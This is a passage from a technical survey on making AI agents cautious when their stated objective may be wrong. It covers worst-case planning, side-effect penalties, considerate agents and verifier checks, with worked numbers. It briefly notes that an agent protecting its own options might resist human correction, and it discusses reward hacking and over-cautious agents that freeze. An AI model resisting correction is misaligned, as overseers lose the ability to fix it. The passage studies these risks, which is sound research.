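The experiments compared a robot that followed the stated objective literally with cautious robots that inferred a posterior distribution over the true objective and planned for the worst case. The cautious robots approximated the posterior in one of two ways, either by sampling alternative rewards or by treating the designer's reward as a set of demonstrations.

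In two proof-of-concept conditions, the robot had ready-made terrain indicators. In one, it had a lava indicator that never changed on the design maps. In the other, it had two sensors whose readings matched on the design maps but differed on lava. In both conditions, the researchers drew the stated objective at random instead of having a person write it.

The other two conditions had no lava indicator, and the robot received only 50 numbers for each square. The designer intended rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In the raw-observation condition, she fitted a weighted sum of the 50 numbers to examples of those three terrains. In the classifier condition, she trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, and gave each label its intended reward.

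The cautious robots did substantially better than the literal one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plotted the rates as bars without giving numbers, but described the avoidance as reliable when the robot had terrain indicators. The pattern was much the same in the raw-observation condition. The classifier condition was much harder for every robot.

The literal robot did worse with a classifier because the classifier had to label each lava square as dirt, grass or target. A square mislabeled as a target was worth ten times as much as dirt, and one such error could be enough to draw the robot onto the lava. For example, if a map had ten lava squares and each independently had a 10 percent chance of being labeled a target, there would be a 65 percent chance of at least one false target.

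The cautious robot had a different difficulty because its candidate objectives were weighted sums of the raw numbers, while the behavior they had to match came from planning on the classifier's labels. A classifier turns gradual differences into sharp ones, which a weighted sum can only approximate. The robot therefore had to find a sum that matched the behavior at all, and also work out which other sums would match it about as well. Finding a match was much easier with raw observations because the stated objective was already a weighted sum.

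It is hard to tell how much of the success came from the inference, because the main experiment did not include a robot that used the inferred distribution but planned for the average, or one that refused to enter terrain it had never seen. With a lava indicator, the second robot would have avoided lava just as well. The two-sensor condition is better evidence for the inference. Each sensor gave a familiar reading and only the combination was new, so a robot that checked each sensor separately would have missed the novelty.

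The measure also did not account for the drawbacks of caution. A robot that never left its starting square would have had a perfect score without reaching the target.

### How the planner was chosen

Before the main experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried every combination of worst-case rule and reference point in the two proof-of-concept conditions. The step rule and the design environment's feature counts did best. The choice of rule mattered most, which they attributed to their small posterior sample.

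These comparisons were a way to pick the best planner, so the main results use a planner selected partly on the same kinds of problem. The step rule's main drawback is that it is too pessimistic about routes that cross several unfamiliar terrains. Lavaland does not show this drawback because lava is the only unfamiliar terrain there.

Huang, Wu and colleagues suggested in *Learning Safe Policies with Expert Guidance* (2018) that this kind of planning may be too pessimistic. Their agent looks for the single worst reward function for the whole problem. It considers every reward function with weights between −1 and 1 under which an expert's behavior comes within a fixed margin of the best possible. An optimization algorithm searches all of these functions rather than a sample. They prove that the search takes polynomial time if solving an ordinary planning problem does.

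In a gridworld with a feature missing from the training environment, the agent avoided the potentially harmful states. But the expert's behavior places no limit on the weight of a feature that the expert never had the chance to encounter or avoid. The worst case for that weight is always −1, the lowest value allowed, so the agent treats new terrain as maximally bad even if people would like it. A better search fixes the sampling problem but doesn't help the agent distinguish harmful new terrain, such as lava, from desirable new terrain, such as gold.

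### Mud in a simulated village

*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) moved the problem to a 3-D simulation of a wheeled robot in a village with asphalt, grass and mud. A person drove the robot around an area without mud, staying almost entirely on asphalt. The robot had no stated objective, so it had to infer weights for the three terrains from this driving.

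Each weight could be −2, −1, 0 or 1, which gives 64 candidate objectives. Before setting out, the robot computed a posterior and chose a single weight for each terrain. If the posterior for a terrain was close enough to uniform, the robot used the lowest possible weight; otherwise it used the average. Ellis and colleagues tested this with a nearly uniform prior and with an informed prior, which encodes preferences among the terrains. The baseline was ordinary maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which finds a single best-fitting set of weights.

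The table gives averages over five runs on each of three test routes.

| Method | Route 1: time in mud | Route 1: path length | Route 2: time in mud | Route 2: path length | Route 3: time in mud | Route 3: path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, uniform prior | 20.9% | 335.8 | 0% | 436.0 | 0% | 454.6 |
| Cautious, informed prior | 6.2% | 343.4 | 0% | 431.0 | 0% | 492.6 |
| Baseline | 31.2% | 327.0 | 17.2% | 267.2 | 89.9% | 465.0 |

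Both cautious robots avoided mud completely on two of the three routes. On route 2, their paths were more than 60 percent longer than the baseline's. On the other routes, their paths ranged from 2 percent shorter to 6 percent longer. The extra distance therefore depended mostly on whether there was a dry way around.

The baseline was easy to beat because it preferred mud to grass. It gave grass a weight of −0.304 but left the weight on mud at its starting value of 0, since nothing in the demonstrations could change that value.

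The results are also weaker evidence for worst-case planning than they appear, because the robot never applied the worst-case rule. Ellis and colleagues measured uncertainty by entropy, on a scale where 1 means that all four weights are equally likely, and had the robot use the lowest weight only if entropy reached 0.99. The entropy for mud was 0.981 with the uniform prior and 0.797 with the informed one, so the robot used mud's average weight in both cases.

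With the uniform prior, the average weight for mud was −0.687. Most of this came from the choice of possible weights, since −2, −1, 0 and 1 average −0.5. The rest arose because the prior ruled out equal weights for all three terrains. The robot was almost certain that asphalt had a weight of 1, so a weight of 1 for mud became less likely. With the informed prior, the average fell to −1.253. The demonstrations contained no mud, so this lower average must also have come from the prior.

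A stricter threshold would have triggered the worst-case rule, but it might not have helped much. Ellis and colleagues note that lowering the threshold to 0.95 would have given both mud and grass a weight of −2 under the uniform prior. The entropy for grass was 0.974, so the threshold would have had to be between 0.974 and 0.981 for the rule to apply to mud alone.

The robot also had an indicator for mud and used the simulator's own terrain labels, so it could not mistake mud for something else. The test is therefore closer to the easier Lavaland conditions than to the condition with a classifier.

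### A real vehicle and richer simulators

In *TravSUITE*, Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026) tested caution about learned costs on a full-size all-terrain vehicle. A neural network learned from about four hours of expert driving to predict a range of possible costs for each patch of ground. The cautious version planned with the conditional value at risk of each patch, which emphasizes the high end of the range. The other version used the same network without this emphasis.

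The test course was about 1.4 kilometers long, with snow, tall vegetation and, on the trail, a set of cones unlike anything in the training data. Without the adjustment, the vehicle planned a path straight through the cones. The cautious version penalized them enough to go around through the grass. Over the course, the cautious version had no collisions and needed one intervention by the safety operator, while the other version had two collisions and needed two interventions. The cautious version was about 6 percent slower, averaging 4.49 meters per second instead of 4.79.

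The operator also had to intervene if the vehicle stopped making progress, so this test, unlike Lavaland, would have penalized a robot that froze. But two collisions on one course are too few to estimate how much safer the cautious version is, and the cones, like the lava, were something to avoid.

Triest and colleagues also made the vehicle more cautious when it drove fast and less cautious when it slowed below a set speed. This helps keep it from getting stuck, but it could also make the vehicle less cautious in front of an unfamiliar obstacle that had made it stop.

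*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) tests objectives that leave out something closer to a real policy concern. In its pandemic simulator, the stated objective covers infections, the level of restrictions and how smoothly the restrictions change. The true objective also includes political cost, weighted as heavily as infections. In its traffic simulator, the stated objective rewards vehicle speed, while the true objective concerns commuting time.

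Liu and colleagues' agent starts from a reference policy, an existing way of acting. Its candidate rewards are all those with a given correlation with the stated objective in the situations that policy visits, and it trains against the worst of them. A second version considers only candidates that are weighted sums of known features. Both were scored on a worst case built from the true objective's features, some of which had been absent in training. The first version's performance hardly changed, but the second version's declined. Restricting the candidates to known features made them more realistic but weakened protection against features missing from the list.

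They also scored the trained agents on 1,000 sampled rewards at each of several levels of correlation. In both simulators, the general version had the highest average score and the lowest variance over a wide range of levels. Its pessimism therefore did not simply improve the worst case while lowering the average. The agents it was compared with were trained to stay close to the reference policy, which is also a cautious approach.

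However, these scores mostly concern familiar situations whose value is uncertain, and they provide little evidence about situations as new as the lava. If the reference policy never visits a situation, the correlation places no limit on how bad that situation might be. Liu and colleagues excluded runs that entered such situations from the worst-case scores and reported their frequency separately.

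### When novelty may be harmless or good

In Lavaland, every unfamiliar terrain was lava. Elsewhere, the benefit of caution depends on how often unfamiliar things are harmful and how much harm they do. In the first lava example, the straight route scored 4 if the terrain was harmless and −296 if it was lava, while the detour scored 1. If a share p of unfamiliar terrains are as bad as lava and the rest are harmless, the straight route scores 4 − 300p on average, so the detour is better when p is above 1 percent. If the bad terrains were only as bad as grass, the straight route would never score below 1, and the detour would have no advantage.

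A fair test would therefore include harmless and beneficial novelties as well as dangerous ones, and would count what the robot loses by avoiding them. *Experience-Driven Continual Learning of Terrain Traversability for Quadruped Robots* (Bricarello, Soares and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot that learned from its own footsteps how easy surfaces are to walk on. In one experiment, a model trained only on the laboratory floor encountered foam and artificial grass. In maps from a model trained on all the surfaces, foam scored lower than the floor, but artificial grass scored almost as high. A robot that avoided both because they were new would have had good reason to avoid the foam, but would have avoided the grass unnecessarily.

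The gridworld experiments in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* come closer to a fair test, because an unvisited square could be either good or bad. The experiments used 100 random worlds of 64 squares, with each square's reward drawn from a bell curve centered at −1. The agent saw five short demonstrations, which covered at most 25 squares. One policy maximized the average return over the inferred rewards, and a cautious one maximized the average of the worst tenth of those returns. The table shows how both policies did under the true reward, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy 100.

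| Inference method | Average-maximizing policy | Cautious policy |
|---|---|---|
| Slow sampling from the true posterior | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| The paper's faster approximation | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| AVRIL, an older fast approximation | −22.2 | 36.7 |

Caution made practically no difference to the true score when the posterior was accurate. With the newer approximation, it lowered the score by about 4 points, though the standard errors of the two scores are around 2 points each. So if novelty is as likely to be good as the agent expects, caution need not do much harm, but it doesn't help much either.

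The test favored the agent because its prior was the same bell curve that generated the rewards. A designer who has forgotten lava cannot supply such an accurate prior. A bell curve also makes extreme rewards very rare, so the worlds contained nothing as bad as lava at −100, which is the kind of case caution is meant for.

AVRIL, the older approximation, was badly overconfident. Its 90 percent intervals contained the true reward only 52 percent of the time. Maximizing average reward under its posterior did worse than acting at random, and the cautious policy scored almost 59 points higher. Caution helped most when the inference was poor, even though the cautious policy relied on the same faulty posterior.

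## Pessimism over possible value functions as a middle course

In the experiments so far, the robots were cautious about the ground they crossed. An agent can be cautious in the same way about destroying options. It estimates how much future value an action would destroy under each candidate objective, and penalizes the action by the largest of these losses.

### From a weighted sum to the largest loss

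With a baseline state s′, a value-difference penalty that counts only losses takes the form

d(s; s′) = Σ w_V · max(V(s′) − V(s), 0)

The sum runs over value functions V, and w_V is the weight of each. A pessimistic agent drops the weights and keeps only the largest loss in its candidate set C:

d(s; s′) = max over V in C of max(V(s′) − V(s), 0)

If C contains only the correct value function, the penalty equals the value that people really lose, which makes it an ideal value-weighted penalty.

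At the opposite extreme, C contains one value function for every state x, and each gives a reward of 1 for reaching its own state and nothing for any other. The value of being in s is then R(s; x), the reachability of x from s. Averaging the losses over this set gives relative reachability, the value-neutral penalty that Krakovna and colleagues proposed. Taking the maximum gives

max over x of [R(s′; x) − R(s; x)] = 1 − R(s; s′)

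The right-hand side is the unreachability penalty, which relative reachability was meant to improve on. The two sides are equal because the loss under the candidate that rewards reaching the baseline state is exactly 1 − R(s; s′). The loss under any other candidate can't be larger, since the agent could always return to the baseline first and go on to x from there.

Pessimism over every possible goal therefore has the known faults of the unreachability penalty. Any change the agent cannot reverse incurs a penalty of 1, so breaking one vase is penalized as much as breaking a hundred. In the gridworld with the sushi on a conveyor belt, for example, the agent could never return to the starting state. When Krakovna and colleagues used that state as the baseline, the penalty was 1 whatever the agent did, so it had no effect on the agent's choices.

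A smaller set of value functions does not automatically solve the problem of the hundred vases. Suppose each of a hundred candidate functions values a different vase at 1 point. Breaking one vase incurs a penalty of 1, and breaking the other ninety-nine adds nothing, because the score under any one candidate falls by at most 1. The penalty grows with the damage only if some candidate assigns value to many of the vases. Breaking them all would lower the score by 100 under a candidate that values every vase at 1 point.

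So a worst-case penalty can behave like either of the approaches it is supposed to lie between, depending on which candidate value functions the designer chooses. The designer needs some knowledge of human values to choose them, but much less than a full description of what people want. It may be enough to know which losses somebody could plausibly mind.

### Dust and photographs

Suppose a household robot can reach 100 states. Sweeping the floor carelessly scatters the dust and makes 10 states with the old dust pattern unreachable. Deleting the only copy of some photographs to free up disk space makes just 1 state unreachable. Nobody wants the old dust pattern back, but somebody may want the photographs.

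A neutral average over states gives a penalty of 0.10 for scattering the dust and 0.01 for deleting the photographs. Suppose instead that the robot has a set of candidate value functions. One of them, which has probability 0.1, assigns a loss of 1 to the deletion, and the others assign it 0. None of them assigns a loss to scattering the dust. The expected loss from the deletion is 0.1 and the worst-case loss is 1, while both are 0 for the dust.

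Changing β, the strength of the penalty, does not fix the neutral average. If each act gains the robot 0.5 points on its stated objective, β must exceed 50 to prevent the deletion, but the robot refuses to sweep once β exceeds 5. With the expected loss, any β above 5 protects the photographs and still allows sweeping. With the worst case, a β above 0.5 is enough.

The expected loss therefore works well when the probabilities are about right. If the designer had assigned a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1 to the candidate that values the photographs, β would have to exceed 500, but the worst case would not change.

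But if the designer adds a candidate value function that assigns a loss of 1 to scattering the dust pattern, the worst case becomes 1 for both acts. This single unreasonable candidate leaves no value of β that makes the robot sweep the floor and keep the photographs. If the new candidate has a probability of 0.001, the expected loss from scattering the dust is only 0.001, and any β between 5 and 500 still makes the robot do both. Using the expected loss can still fail if the probabilities are wrong.

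The designer could leave out the dust candidate by judging that nobody has such a preference. That is easier than judging how likely it is that somebody treasures a particular set of photographs, but it is still a judgment about human values, and the robot cannot make it by counting states.

### Three ways to be considerate

The closest existing implementation is *Be Considerate*, in which Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give the agent a probability distribution over value functions. The agent acts first, and others act in the same environment once it has finished. When it stops in state s, it receives a bonus of γ · α₂ · F(s) on top of its task reward. γ is the discount factor, and α₂ is a "caring coefficient" that sets how much the bonus matters. They define F in three ways:

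| Version | F(s) |
|---|---|
| Expected value | Σ P(V) · V(s) |
| Worst case | the lowest V(s) among candidates with P(V) above 0 |
| No negative change | Σ P(V) · min(V(s), V(s₀)) |

Here s₀ is the initial state. In the no-negative-change version, the agent loses reward if a candidate's value ends up lower than at the start but gains nothing if it ends up higher. Decreases and increases in the same candidate's value can still cancel out, so the agent might cause damage and then do just enough good to offset it.

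Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues show that the expected version includes an earlier value-neutral method as a special case. If there is no discounting and each candidate is the value function for a possible future task, the expected version matches the auxiliary reward from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 work on future tasks. If the environment is also deterministic, the no-negative-change version matches that method with the starting state as the baseline. The designer can move from a neutral penalty to a value-weighted one just by changing the distribution over value functions.

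The worst-case penalty on lost options described above does not exactly match any of the three versions. The worst-case version measures how well off the worst-off candidate ends up, regardless of how it started. The no-negative-change version measures losses but averages them. The penalty would take the minimum from the worst-case version and the comparison with s₀ from the no-negative-change version.

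The versions behave differently in a gridworld where agents play with a doll. The first agent plays with it and leaves it somewhere for whichever agent comes next, and every step loses the agent 1 point. With the expected version, the first agent leaves the doll close to most of the others. With the worst-case version, it minimizes the doll's distance to the farthest agent. With the no-negative-change version, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for one of the others.

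In a numerical version, five agents in a corridor are equally likely to come next, from positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the doll starts at position 10. If carrying the doll loses no points, the expected version puts it at position 2, where the average distance is lowest. The worst-case version puts it at position 5, so that nobody walks more than 5 steps. The agent at position 10 is then 5 points worse off than if the doll had stayed put. A penalty on the largest loss would leave the doll at position 10, as the no-negative-change version does.

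The doll example also mixes two kinds of pessimism. Its value functions belong to different agents, but the same formulas apply if they are guesses about what one person wants. Favoring the worst-off agent promotes fairness, while favoring the guess under which the outcome is worst guards against one's own ignorance. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also define a reward that separates the two by averaging over the guesses about each agent and then taking the minimum across agents. In *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) return to this idea and suggest other ways to combine people's interests, such as voting or giving extra weight to those with the lowest expected returns.

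### What the Craft-World experiments test

The main experiments take place in Craft-World, a gridworld inspired by Minecraft. Two agents each have to collect wood and a hammer, unlock a factory and build a box. The factory has only one key, so if the first agent leaves with it, the second cannot finish.

When the second agent started only after the first had left, a first agent with α₂ at 0 kept the key. With a positive α₂, it returned the key on its way out. At higher settings, it also carried extra materials to the factory, losing 12 points by doing so, and left the key near the door where the second agent would come in. The agents' combined reward was highest at a middle setting, because at high settings the first agent made sacrifices that lowered its own reward by at least as much as they raised the second agent's.

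The table shows the rewards when both agents worked at the same time.

| Caring coefficient α₂ | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| About 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so it returns the key when α₂ exceeds 1/90. When α₂ exceeds 1, the first agent lets the second agent use the key first, giving up 8 points so that the second agent can gain 8.

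These results show that a small amount of concern for others can prevent a large loss. They do not test pessimism, though, because the first agent's bonus came from the second agent's actual rewards. The candidate set therefore contained only the correct value function, so the expected value and the worst case were the same. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues show the worst-case version behaving differently only in the doll example, which is qualitative.

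In another of their examples, concern for others can go too far. One agent has a garden on the shortest path to an exit and loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. The acting agent goes around the garden when its coefficient for that agent is 1, but at 10 it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take a longer route as well. A penalty on losses alone should avoid this, since the acting agent would get no credit for making the garden safer than it was at the start.

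The bonus can also give an agent a reason never to finish. Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and γ is 0.99, so that the discounted total for wandering forever is −100. If the final bonus would be −200, the agent does better by wandering. The risk is greater with the worst-case version, because the lowest candidate value can be far below the average. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the best policy always finishes if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and finishing is possible. Penalizing only losses would also help, because an agent that left everything as it found it could stop without a penalty.

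Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open how to obtain a realistic distribution over value functions. They suggest observing the environment, running simulations or crowdsourcing, and they warn that a mistake in the distribution could make a harmful policy look beneficial. In their experiments, they usually trained the other agents first and used the resulting value functions, which guaranteed that the candidates were correct.

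Their approach does suggest that the people who will use a room after the robot are a useful source of candidates, since they may care about things the robot's designer never considered. A student with a severe allergy, for example, would have reason to mention contaminated kitchen surfaces even if the designer had thought only about cooking.

### Why not use the expected loss?

If the agent's probabilities are trustworthy, there is a good argument for averaging. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, model an agent that does not know the true objective but will learn it later. At each step, it has a probability p of finding out, and from then on it pursues the true objective as well as possible. Until then, it can maximize its expected true reward by acting on

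E[R(s)] − (p/(1 − p)) · E[V_R(s′) − V_R(s)]

R is a possible true reward function, and V_R(s) is the most value the agent could attain under R from state s. The baseline s′ is the state a fixed default policy would have reached, averaged over chance outcomes. The agent discounts the future more heavily, with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ.

The second term penalizes expected lost value, and the penalty's strength can be interpreted in terms of p. The strength is 1/9 when p is 0.1 and rises to 1 when p is 0.5, because the agent will probably need its options sooner when p is higher. Gains under some objectives can offset losses under others, so the agent has no reason to single out the worst objective.

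The case for pessimism is that the probabilities may be wrong. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution over objectives, like the objective itself, is hard to specify in practice. They hope that existing side-effect penalties work reasonably well without depending much on the distribution.

They tested this in two gridworlds with attainable utility preservation, the value-neutral penalty based on auxiliary goals. In one, the agent could push a crate into a corner on its way to a goal, and in the other it could bump into a person. The agent's score was the value of its first 10 steps under a possible true objective, plus the most value it could attain from there once it had learned that objective. The table shows the difference between this score and that of an agent without a penalty.

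| True objective | Crate | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal without the side effect | +472 | +495 |
| The exact opposite | −2 | −20 |
| Average over 1,000 random objectives | +15.59 | +1.22 |

The penalized agent gained a lot if the designer wanted to avoid the side effect and lost little if she wanted the opposite. A neutral penalty therefore gave fairly good worst-case protection over these two objectives without a list of candidate objectives. The results on the random objectives were less favorable. The penalized agent did better on 780 of them in the crate world but on only 493 in the other world, and Turner and colleagues were unsure why the results differed.

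The expected value in their model is also the agent's own ability to pursue each objective. They point out that an agent that protects this ability might prevent people from correcting it. *Be Considerate* avoids part of this problem by using other agents' value functions, so an option that only the agent can use has no value in itself.

### Putting candidates on one scale

Like worst-case planning, a penalty on the largest loss depends on the units of each candidate value function. Suppose one candidate assigns a loss of 1 to deleting the photographs, and another assigns a loss of 1 to each speck of dust that moves. If careless sweeping moves 5,000 specks, it appears 5,000 times as bad as deleting the photographs. A weighted average could offset the large numbers by giving the second candidate a small weight, but a worst-case agent doesn't use weights.

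*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) notes that value functions represent the same preferences if they differ only by a positive scaling factor and an added constant. It assumes in its simpler model that human and agent values share a calibrated scale, and in its more general model it uses one standard representative from each group of equivalent functions. Comparing losses removes the added constant but not the scaling factor, so the designer still has to choose a unit.

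One option is to divide each candidate's values by the difference between its best and worst possible outcomes, so that no loss can exceed 1. But this gives the most protection to candidates that depend on few things. The dust candidate depends only on the dust, so scattering all of it is a loss of 1. If the photographs candidate also includes the house burning down, as a loss 1,000 times larger than deleting the photographs, the loss from deleting them shrinks to about 0.001. Making the candidate more realistic therefore makes the photographs easier to sacrifice.

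The worst possible outcome may not be a sensible reference point. Marklund and colleagues interpret it as what a malicious and knowledgeable agent would bring about, whereas the usual concern is an agent that does harm as a byproduct. They also reject the best possible outcome, because an agent can fall short of it and still be beneficial. They instead propose a baseline value, which helps distinguish harm from benefit but does not determine how large one candidate value function's losses are in another's units.

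The designer could instead divide each candidate's values by their standard deviation across states. In the original example, suppose the photographs candidate assigns 1 to the one state that the deletion destroys and 0 to the other 99, and the dust candidate assigns 1 to the ten states with the old dust pattern and 0 to the other 90. The standard deviations are about 0.10 and 0.30, so the losses become about 10 for the photographs and 3.3 for the dust.

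This answer is sensible, but the reason for it is poor, because the photographs count for more only by appearing in fewer states. If the robot's map of the world had ten states with the photographs intact, for instance because it recorded which folder they were in, the two losses would be equal. Like a value-neutral average, this method depends on how the designer divides the world into states.

A third possibility is to give every candidate the same natural unit. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), a paper on preserving people's power, defines each goal as an event that either happens or does not. The value of a state is then the probability that a person achieves the goal from there. This value lies between 0 and 1, so nobody can dominate the total by having very strong preferences. The drawback is that a passing wish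 has the same maximum value as a desperate need.

A worst case over all such goals would again make every irreversible loss cost the maximum. Heitzig and Potham add the goals up instead. A person's power, measured in bits, is

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

where C is the person's ability to achieve a goal, the sum runs over all possible goals, and ζ is a number above 1 that favors goals the person can achieve reliably. Someone who can achieve any of 100 goals with certainty has about 6.64 bits. If each state in the household example is a goal, scattering the dust costs about 0.15 bits and deleting the photographs about 0.015. The dust still counts ten times as much, because the measure treats all goals alike.

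They introduce something closer to pessimism when they combine people. In Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, the total is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

with the sum over people. The larger ξ is, the more the people with the least power matter. If ξ is 3, reducing one person from 1 bit to 0 outweighs any gain for seven others who started with 1 bit each. This is a softened worst case over people rather than over guesses about their goals, so an implausible goal cannot control the result by itself.

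Heitzig and Potham deliberately avoid having the robot infer what people want. Their working hypothesis is that an agent can be both safe and useful without doing so. They also describe a middle ground, in which the robot updates a probability distribution over people's goals and uses it to weight the sum. The robot could then learn that people care more about photographs than dust, but it would again depend on probabilities. They warn that a convenient but inaccurate choice of possible goals could lead to wishful thinking.

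In *Be Considerate*, the designer can adjust the scale by choosing a caring coefficient for each agent. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues concede that suitable coefficients may be hard to determine, and they describe comparing people's rewards as a classic philosophical problem. Each method in effect sets how large a loss to one person is as bad as a given loss to another, which cannot be determined from the value functions alone.

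### Softening the worst case

After settling on a scale, a designer still has to stop one strange candidate from ruling out useful actions. In the household example, suppose the photographs candidate has a probability of 0.1 and the dust candidate 0.001, each with a loss of 1. The remaining candidates assign no loss to either. The table compares several penalties.

| Penalty | Scattering dust | Deleting photographs |
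|---|---|---|
| Neutral average over states | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Expected loss | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Worst case | 1 | 1 |
| Worst case, ignoring candidates below 1 percent | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the worst 5 percent | 0.02 | 1 |

A probability cut-off gives the clearest separation, but its result depends on how finely the designer divides the candidates. Suppose she replaces the photographs candidate with 20 equally likely versions that differ only in which other belongings they value. Each has a probability of 0.005, so the cut-off removes them all, and the robot deletes the photographs. *Be Considerate* in effect uses a cut-off of zero, which avoids this problem but lets in any candidate the designer has not ruled out completely.

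Averaging over the worst tail, as CVaR does, is more stable. The 20 versions together still make up 10 percent of the distribution, so the average penalty over the worst 5 percent remains 1. But if the tail covers only the worst 0.1 percent, both acts have a penalty of 1 again. The designer therefore has to choose a tail much wider than the probability of unreasonable candidates but no wider than the probability of the serious ones.

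For minimax regret, suppose an act gains the robot g points under every candidate, but one candidate also subtracts 1 point for it. If the robot acts, its largest regret is 1 − g. If it holds back, its largest regret is g, under the candidates that don't subtract the point. It therefore acts when g is above 0.5, whereas with the worst-case penalty and a β of 1 it would need g to be above 1. This makes the robot less likely to freeze, but it still treats the dust and the photographs alike, so with a gain of 0.6 it would both sweep the floor and delete the photographs.

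A stricter approach forbids losses instead of penalizing them. An AI is non-obstructive with respect to a set of goals if turning it on does not reduce people's ability to achieve any of them. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) analyzes this concept alongside formal conditions for keeping an AI under human control. Non-obstruction requires the largest loss in the worst-case penalty to be zero when the baseline is a world without the AI and the value functions measure what people can achieve. It would rule out an act that lowered value by 1 point under one candidate and raised it by 10 points under each of nine others. The designer could allow a small loss under each candidate, but what counts as small again depends on the scale.

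Even the penalized form of caution can leave an agent doing very little. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) compares a planner that subtracts the variance of each state's reward with one that uses the worst case among sampled reward functions. Both took more certain actions than an ordinary planner, but in the example routes both also stayed close to the start, because the penalty for uncertainty was large compared with the reward available elsewhere. Those planners were cautious about rewards rather than lost options, but a large candidate set could have the same effect on an agent that tries to avoid losing options.

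More recent work on lost options still mostly averages over value functions. The agent in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), for example, uses several value functions from imagined situations. For each one, it compares taking an action with doing nothing at that step, and its penalty is the average of the negative changes. Averaging makes one odd value function less likely to block an action, but it also gives less weight to a severe loss under one value function when the others show no change, as would happen if only one candidate assigned value to the photographs.

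## Guarantees from pessimism, and sets that omit the true objective

If the true objective is in the candidate set, worst-case planning guarantees a minimum true score, because a plan's worst-case score is the lowest it gets under any candidate. Averaging over the candidates gives no such guarantee for any one of them, including the true one. The worst-case guarantee does not apply if the set omits the true objective.

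### The elementary guarantee

Let J(π, w) be the expected score of plan π under candidate w, and let w* be the true objective. If w* belongs to the candidate set C, then

J(π, w*) ≥ min over w in C of J(π, w)

because the lowest number in a list cannot exceed any other number in it. The inequality holds for every plan, however the robot found it. A robot that maximizes its worst-case score picks the plan with the highest floor.

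In the earlier two-route example, the lava weight could be −10, −1 or +8, and the floors were −13 for the short route and −8 for the long one. If the true lava weight were −100, the short route, with its one step on lava, would score −103, 90 points below its supposed floor. The long route touches no lava, so it would still score −8.

The set does not have to list the true objective exactly. When scores are weighted sums of features, a weighted average of two candidates gives every plan the same weighted average of their two scores, which is never below the lower score. The three lava weights therefore cover every weight from −10 to +8.

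The guarantee is more useful when the robot measures scores against a baseline plan, because the best worst-case score is then at least zero. If the true objective is in the set, the robot does at least as well as the baseline. Minimax regret has a similar guarantee, since the robot's true shortfall from the best plan is at most its chosen plan's largest regret over the set.

### A property to check before acting

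Because the inequality holds for any plan, a separate program, called a verifier, could check a plan before the robot carries it out. With a baseline plan b and a permitted loss L, the property is

J(b, w) − J(π, w) ≤ L for every w in C, where C contains w* with probability at least 1 − δ

The verifier needs a world model that predicts the feature counts of both plans, a baseline, and a candidate set C that it can search completely. If C is a finite list, the verifier can test the candidates one at a time. If C is a convex region with flat sides, the verifier only has to test the corners, because a weighted sum reaches its extremes there. If each of 20 weights can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the region has more than a million corners, but the verifier can skip them because the largest loss is the sum of the 20 absolute differences in feature counts.

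The verifier cannot establish δ this way. That probability comes from the inference that produced the set, so it depends on the prior and the model of the designer's mistakes.

A random sample of candidates supports a weaker check. After the robot has chosen a plan, the verifier draws 99 new candidates from the posterior. If the posterior is correct, the true objective is like one more draw, so it has at most a 1 percent chance of giving the plan a larger loss than all 99 do. The robot must not have planned with these 99 candidates, because it would then favor plans that happened to score well on them.

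Marklund and colleagues' definition of catastrophic performance suggests a unit for L. It uses two reference values. The baseline value, V_base, is the expected true return if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value, V_orth, is the expected true return of a very simple sequence of states that has nothing to do with what the designer wants. In the building game Minecraft, for example, this could be a world of random blocks or empty air where a city used to be. Performance V is η-catastrophic if

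V ≤ η·V_orth + (1 − η)·V_base

At η = 1, the agent has lost the baseline's entire advantage over the orthogonal sequence. In the gridworld example, the baseline's value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal sequence's is 0, so an agent that never falls more than 0.78 below the baseline loses at most a tenth of that advantage.

A small chance of omitting the true objective can matter more than the permitted loss. Returns in this gridworld lie between −10 and 10, so an agent whose set omits the true objective could lose up to 20. If the chance of omission, δ, is 5 percent, the limit on the expected loss rises from 0.78 to about 1.74, which is 22 percent of the difference.

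Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a similar check for AI systems in general in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, describe its three components as a world model, a specification of unacceptable states, and a verifier that checks actions or policies against the specification. The specification can be uncertain. Designers might write it in ordinary language, and the system would keep a probability distribution over what they meant. This protects against committing to one wrong reading, but it helps with something the designers never mentioned only if one of the readings covers it. Bengio and colleagues consider it an open question whether anyone can carry out the program.

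### Pessimism over world models

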